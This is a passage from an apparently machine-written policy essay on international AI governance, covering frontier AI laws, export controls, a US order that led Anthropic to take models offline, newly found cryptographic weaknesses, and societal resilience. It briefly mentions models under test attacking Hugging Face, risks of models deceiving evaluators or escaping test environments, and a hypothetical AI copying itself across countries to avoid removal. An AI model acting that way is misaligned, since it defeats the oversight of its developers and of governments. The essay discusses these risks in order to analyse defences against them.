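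Amodei also expects good practices to spread without an agreement. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to lead the race to have this influence, and that doing so also induces others to race. Both effects are plausible. Companies are most likely to copy precautions that are cheap or attract staff and customers, so filters and safety reports may spread faster than long delays.

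### What national and state laws add

Unlike the White House accord, a law can bind developers that would not take a precaution voluntarily. The new American state laws mostly require companies to disclose and check what they do, and largely let them choose their own safeguards. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises New York's and California's rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits in Illinois.

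| Rule | In force | What it requires | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from attack and report serious incidents | Any developer that offers such a model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days | Large frontier developers |
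| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Large frontier developers |
| China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | August 2023 | Duties on training data, content and user protection, with security assessments and filings for some services | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
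| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance only | Developers should check safety during training | Nobody is legally bound |

None of these laws is mainly meant to protect foreigners, but people in other countries, including those with no AI law, can benefit from better testing if a developer uses the same safeguards everywhere. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might evade human oversight. Including internal models matters because the Hugging Face attack came from models under test, which a rule limited to finished products would not cover.

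Incident reports are less useful abroad, because companies send them to the authorities named in the law, not to victims in other countries. If companies had been required to warn victims anywhere within 72 hours, Australia would have learned of the health portal breach about 26 days sooner. A duty to tell New York would not by itself have made any difference. Penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. The first audits in Illinois are due in 2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears that agents could take over much of the internet.

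China's binding rules leave a different gap. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. But it may be unclear whether a company that only releases a model's weights is offering a service. People abroad who download Chinese open-weight models could therefore be among those the rules protect least.

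China's framework covers frontier risks more fully than its binding rules do. It identifies risks from models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. Neither the framework nor American law gives independent evaluators a legal right to follow a model's training. In September 2026 the same Chinese standards committee opened a consultation on a guide to developing AI agents securely, which is also non-binding. On paper, the two governments recognise some of the same dangers. Each could turn its guidance or voluntary promises into domestic law without the other's permission, and similar laws would give them something concrete to compare in later talks.

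### Export controls

Governments use export controls to try to reduce the danger from abroad by keeping technology away from rivals. American limits on advanced chips make it harder for Chinese developers to train the largest models. Gan finds that slowing a follower's own research, or its learning from the leader, makes it take longer to catch up.

Under Gan's simple formula, if chip controls halved the speed of the follower's own research, the follower would need about 16.5 months to catch a paused leader instead of about 12. Halving what the follower learns from the leader would have the same effect. The extra time would make it easier to respond to a secret advance, so export controls could in principle help a pause last.

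They could also make a pause harder to obtain. Amodei's September plan included tighter limits on chips and on distillation, which helped Global Times present it as a "Cold War manual", as Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. Suppose China values the added safety from a joint pause at 3 and the harm of staying in second place at 2. It gains 1 overall and accepts. If export controls would widen the gap during the pause and raise that harm to 4, China refuses, even if it takes the danger just as seriously.

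The chip controls don't seem to have prevented agreements that require few concessions, since the two countries announced an incident channel while the controls stayed in place. There is no comparable evidence for agreements that require major concessions, such as one to pause. The United States might also get more safety by offering to relax some controls in exchange for inspections than by keeping them all. That depends on whether it could restore them quickly if China cheated, because chips already delivered would stay in China.

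In June 2026 the Trump administration extended its restrictions beyond chips to finished models. It ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), this was the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

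Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses. In LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company argues that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier, it had called for stronger government powers to block dangerous models, but it objected that the order limiting foreign access did not follow fair, fact-based rules.

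The order might have kept a dangerous tool from foreign attackers, but it also took Mythos 5 from any foreign company using it to find its own weaknesses. Anthropic released newer versions of both models in November, so the interruption was temporary. But users in allied countries had learned that the US government could cut off their access to an AI model without warning, which gives them a reason to keep an alternative, perhaps a Chinese one. If many did, the United States would lose some influence over which models people abroad use.

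### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies did not name the algorithms. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American "post-quantum" standards were unaffected. Both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

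Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

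Each organisation can do a great deal to protect itself here without any promise from its rivals. It can find where it uses the older algorithms, install the new ones and re-encrypt its stored files. This protects those files from any attacker.

Communication with others is more complicated, because two computers can use an algorithm only if both support it. A bank that has upgraded its servers may have to fall back on the older method when a customer's computer has not been upgraded. If half of all organisations have upgraded, and organisations contact one another at random, only a quarter of their connections have the new protection. If 90 per cent have upgraded, 81 per cent of connections have it. An organisation can refuse to use the older method, but then it cuts off anyone who has not upgraded.

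Self-protection therefore depends on a standard that others had already accepted. Cryptographers designed the new algorithms to withstand future quantum computers, which could break some older methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened a public competition in 2016, in which researchers from many countries proposed algorithms and tried to break one another's. The institute published its first finished standards in August 2024. Without that work, companies in December 2026 would have had to wait for replacement algorithms or choose incompatible ones.

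The standards don't fit a strict version of Aizenman's theory, because experts cooperated on them years before any emergency. They fit Eichengreen's conditions much better, since the subject was technical, institutions for it already existed, and everyone gained from using the same algorithms. A company also has no reason to secretly abandon a common standard, whereas a developer in a joint pause might gain a great deal by cheating.

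Even so, some people will be less safe than others. Nobody can recall encrypted messages that an attacker has already copied and may one day be able to read. Companies with few specialists will probably take longer to replace old equipment. The first warnings went to the United States and at least one ally. Publishing the methods at once would have helped attackers, so the companies had good reason to keep them secret. But a government that knows of a weakness early can protect its own networks and might also use it to read other countries' messages. Nothing public shows that the United States has done this, but governments that were not briefed may still suspect it, which could make them less willing to share their own discoveries.

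### Preparing society for failures

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and keep essential services running. The researchers expect AI to change society deeply but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They therefore want governments to reform institutions as well as monitor developers.

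One argument for resilience is that prevention has to work every time. Mengesha notes that even 99 per cent reliability would be unlikely to contain every failure. If safeguards have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. Further safeguards might make each attempt less likely to succeed, but being able to work without its usual AI model helps a hospital even when safeguards fail.

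Mengesha blames underinvestment on a mismatch between who pays and who gains. Suppose a backup system would cost a power company 6 and save it 4 in expected losses, while saving its customers another 5. The company won't buy the system, even though the total savings of 9 exceed the cost. A subsidy of a little over 2, or a rule that requires the backup, would solve the problem. This is also a collective action problem, but it can be solved without a treaty because all the parties live under one government.

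Total spending on resilience to AI is hard to establish because much of it is in the budgets of hospitals, emergency services and computer security departments. A few sums are labelled as resilience funding. In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. In October 2025 OpenAI's foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work on AI resilience, without saying how much would go to each. These sums show some interest in resilience, but not whether a particular hospital or power company could cope with a failure. Without that information, it is hard to assess the claim that resilience is neglected.

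Mengesha's proposed registry would be an inexpensive way to find out whether organisations' emergency plans conflict, or whether everyone expects someone else to act. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would file plans for what they would do and when. Each organisation would still plan for itself, but a government could later share parts of the registry with another government to compare plans. Companies may resist because a precise plan limits their freedom and reveals which trade-offs they are willing to make.

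How far resilience can replace an agreement depends on whether the emergency ends before the backup runs out. If a hospital can work by hand for three days and the developer repairs its model in one, the backup is enough. If an attacker has destroyed the hospital's records, or the developer has withdrawn the model for good, the same backup keeps the hospital working for only three days. Like South Korea's reserves, a backup also has to grow as dependence grows.

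Protection can also shift harm onto others. A criminal who can attack only one bank will choose the weakest, so when nine of ten banks improve their security, the tenth faces more attacks. This shift matters less when AI agents can attack all ten at once, but those agents also find every bank that has done nothing. Those who are well defended may also contribute less to a shared defence, as in the private solution trap.

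Stockpiles of medicine, better ventilation and fast vaccine production would reduce deaths in an engineered epidemic that began abroad, but would not prevent it. They would also be useful in a natural epidemic. An AI system that copied itself onto computers in many countries would be even harder to defend against, because a government can clean its own networks but can't order anyone abroad to clean theirs. The system could return from any country where copies remained.
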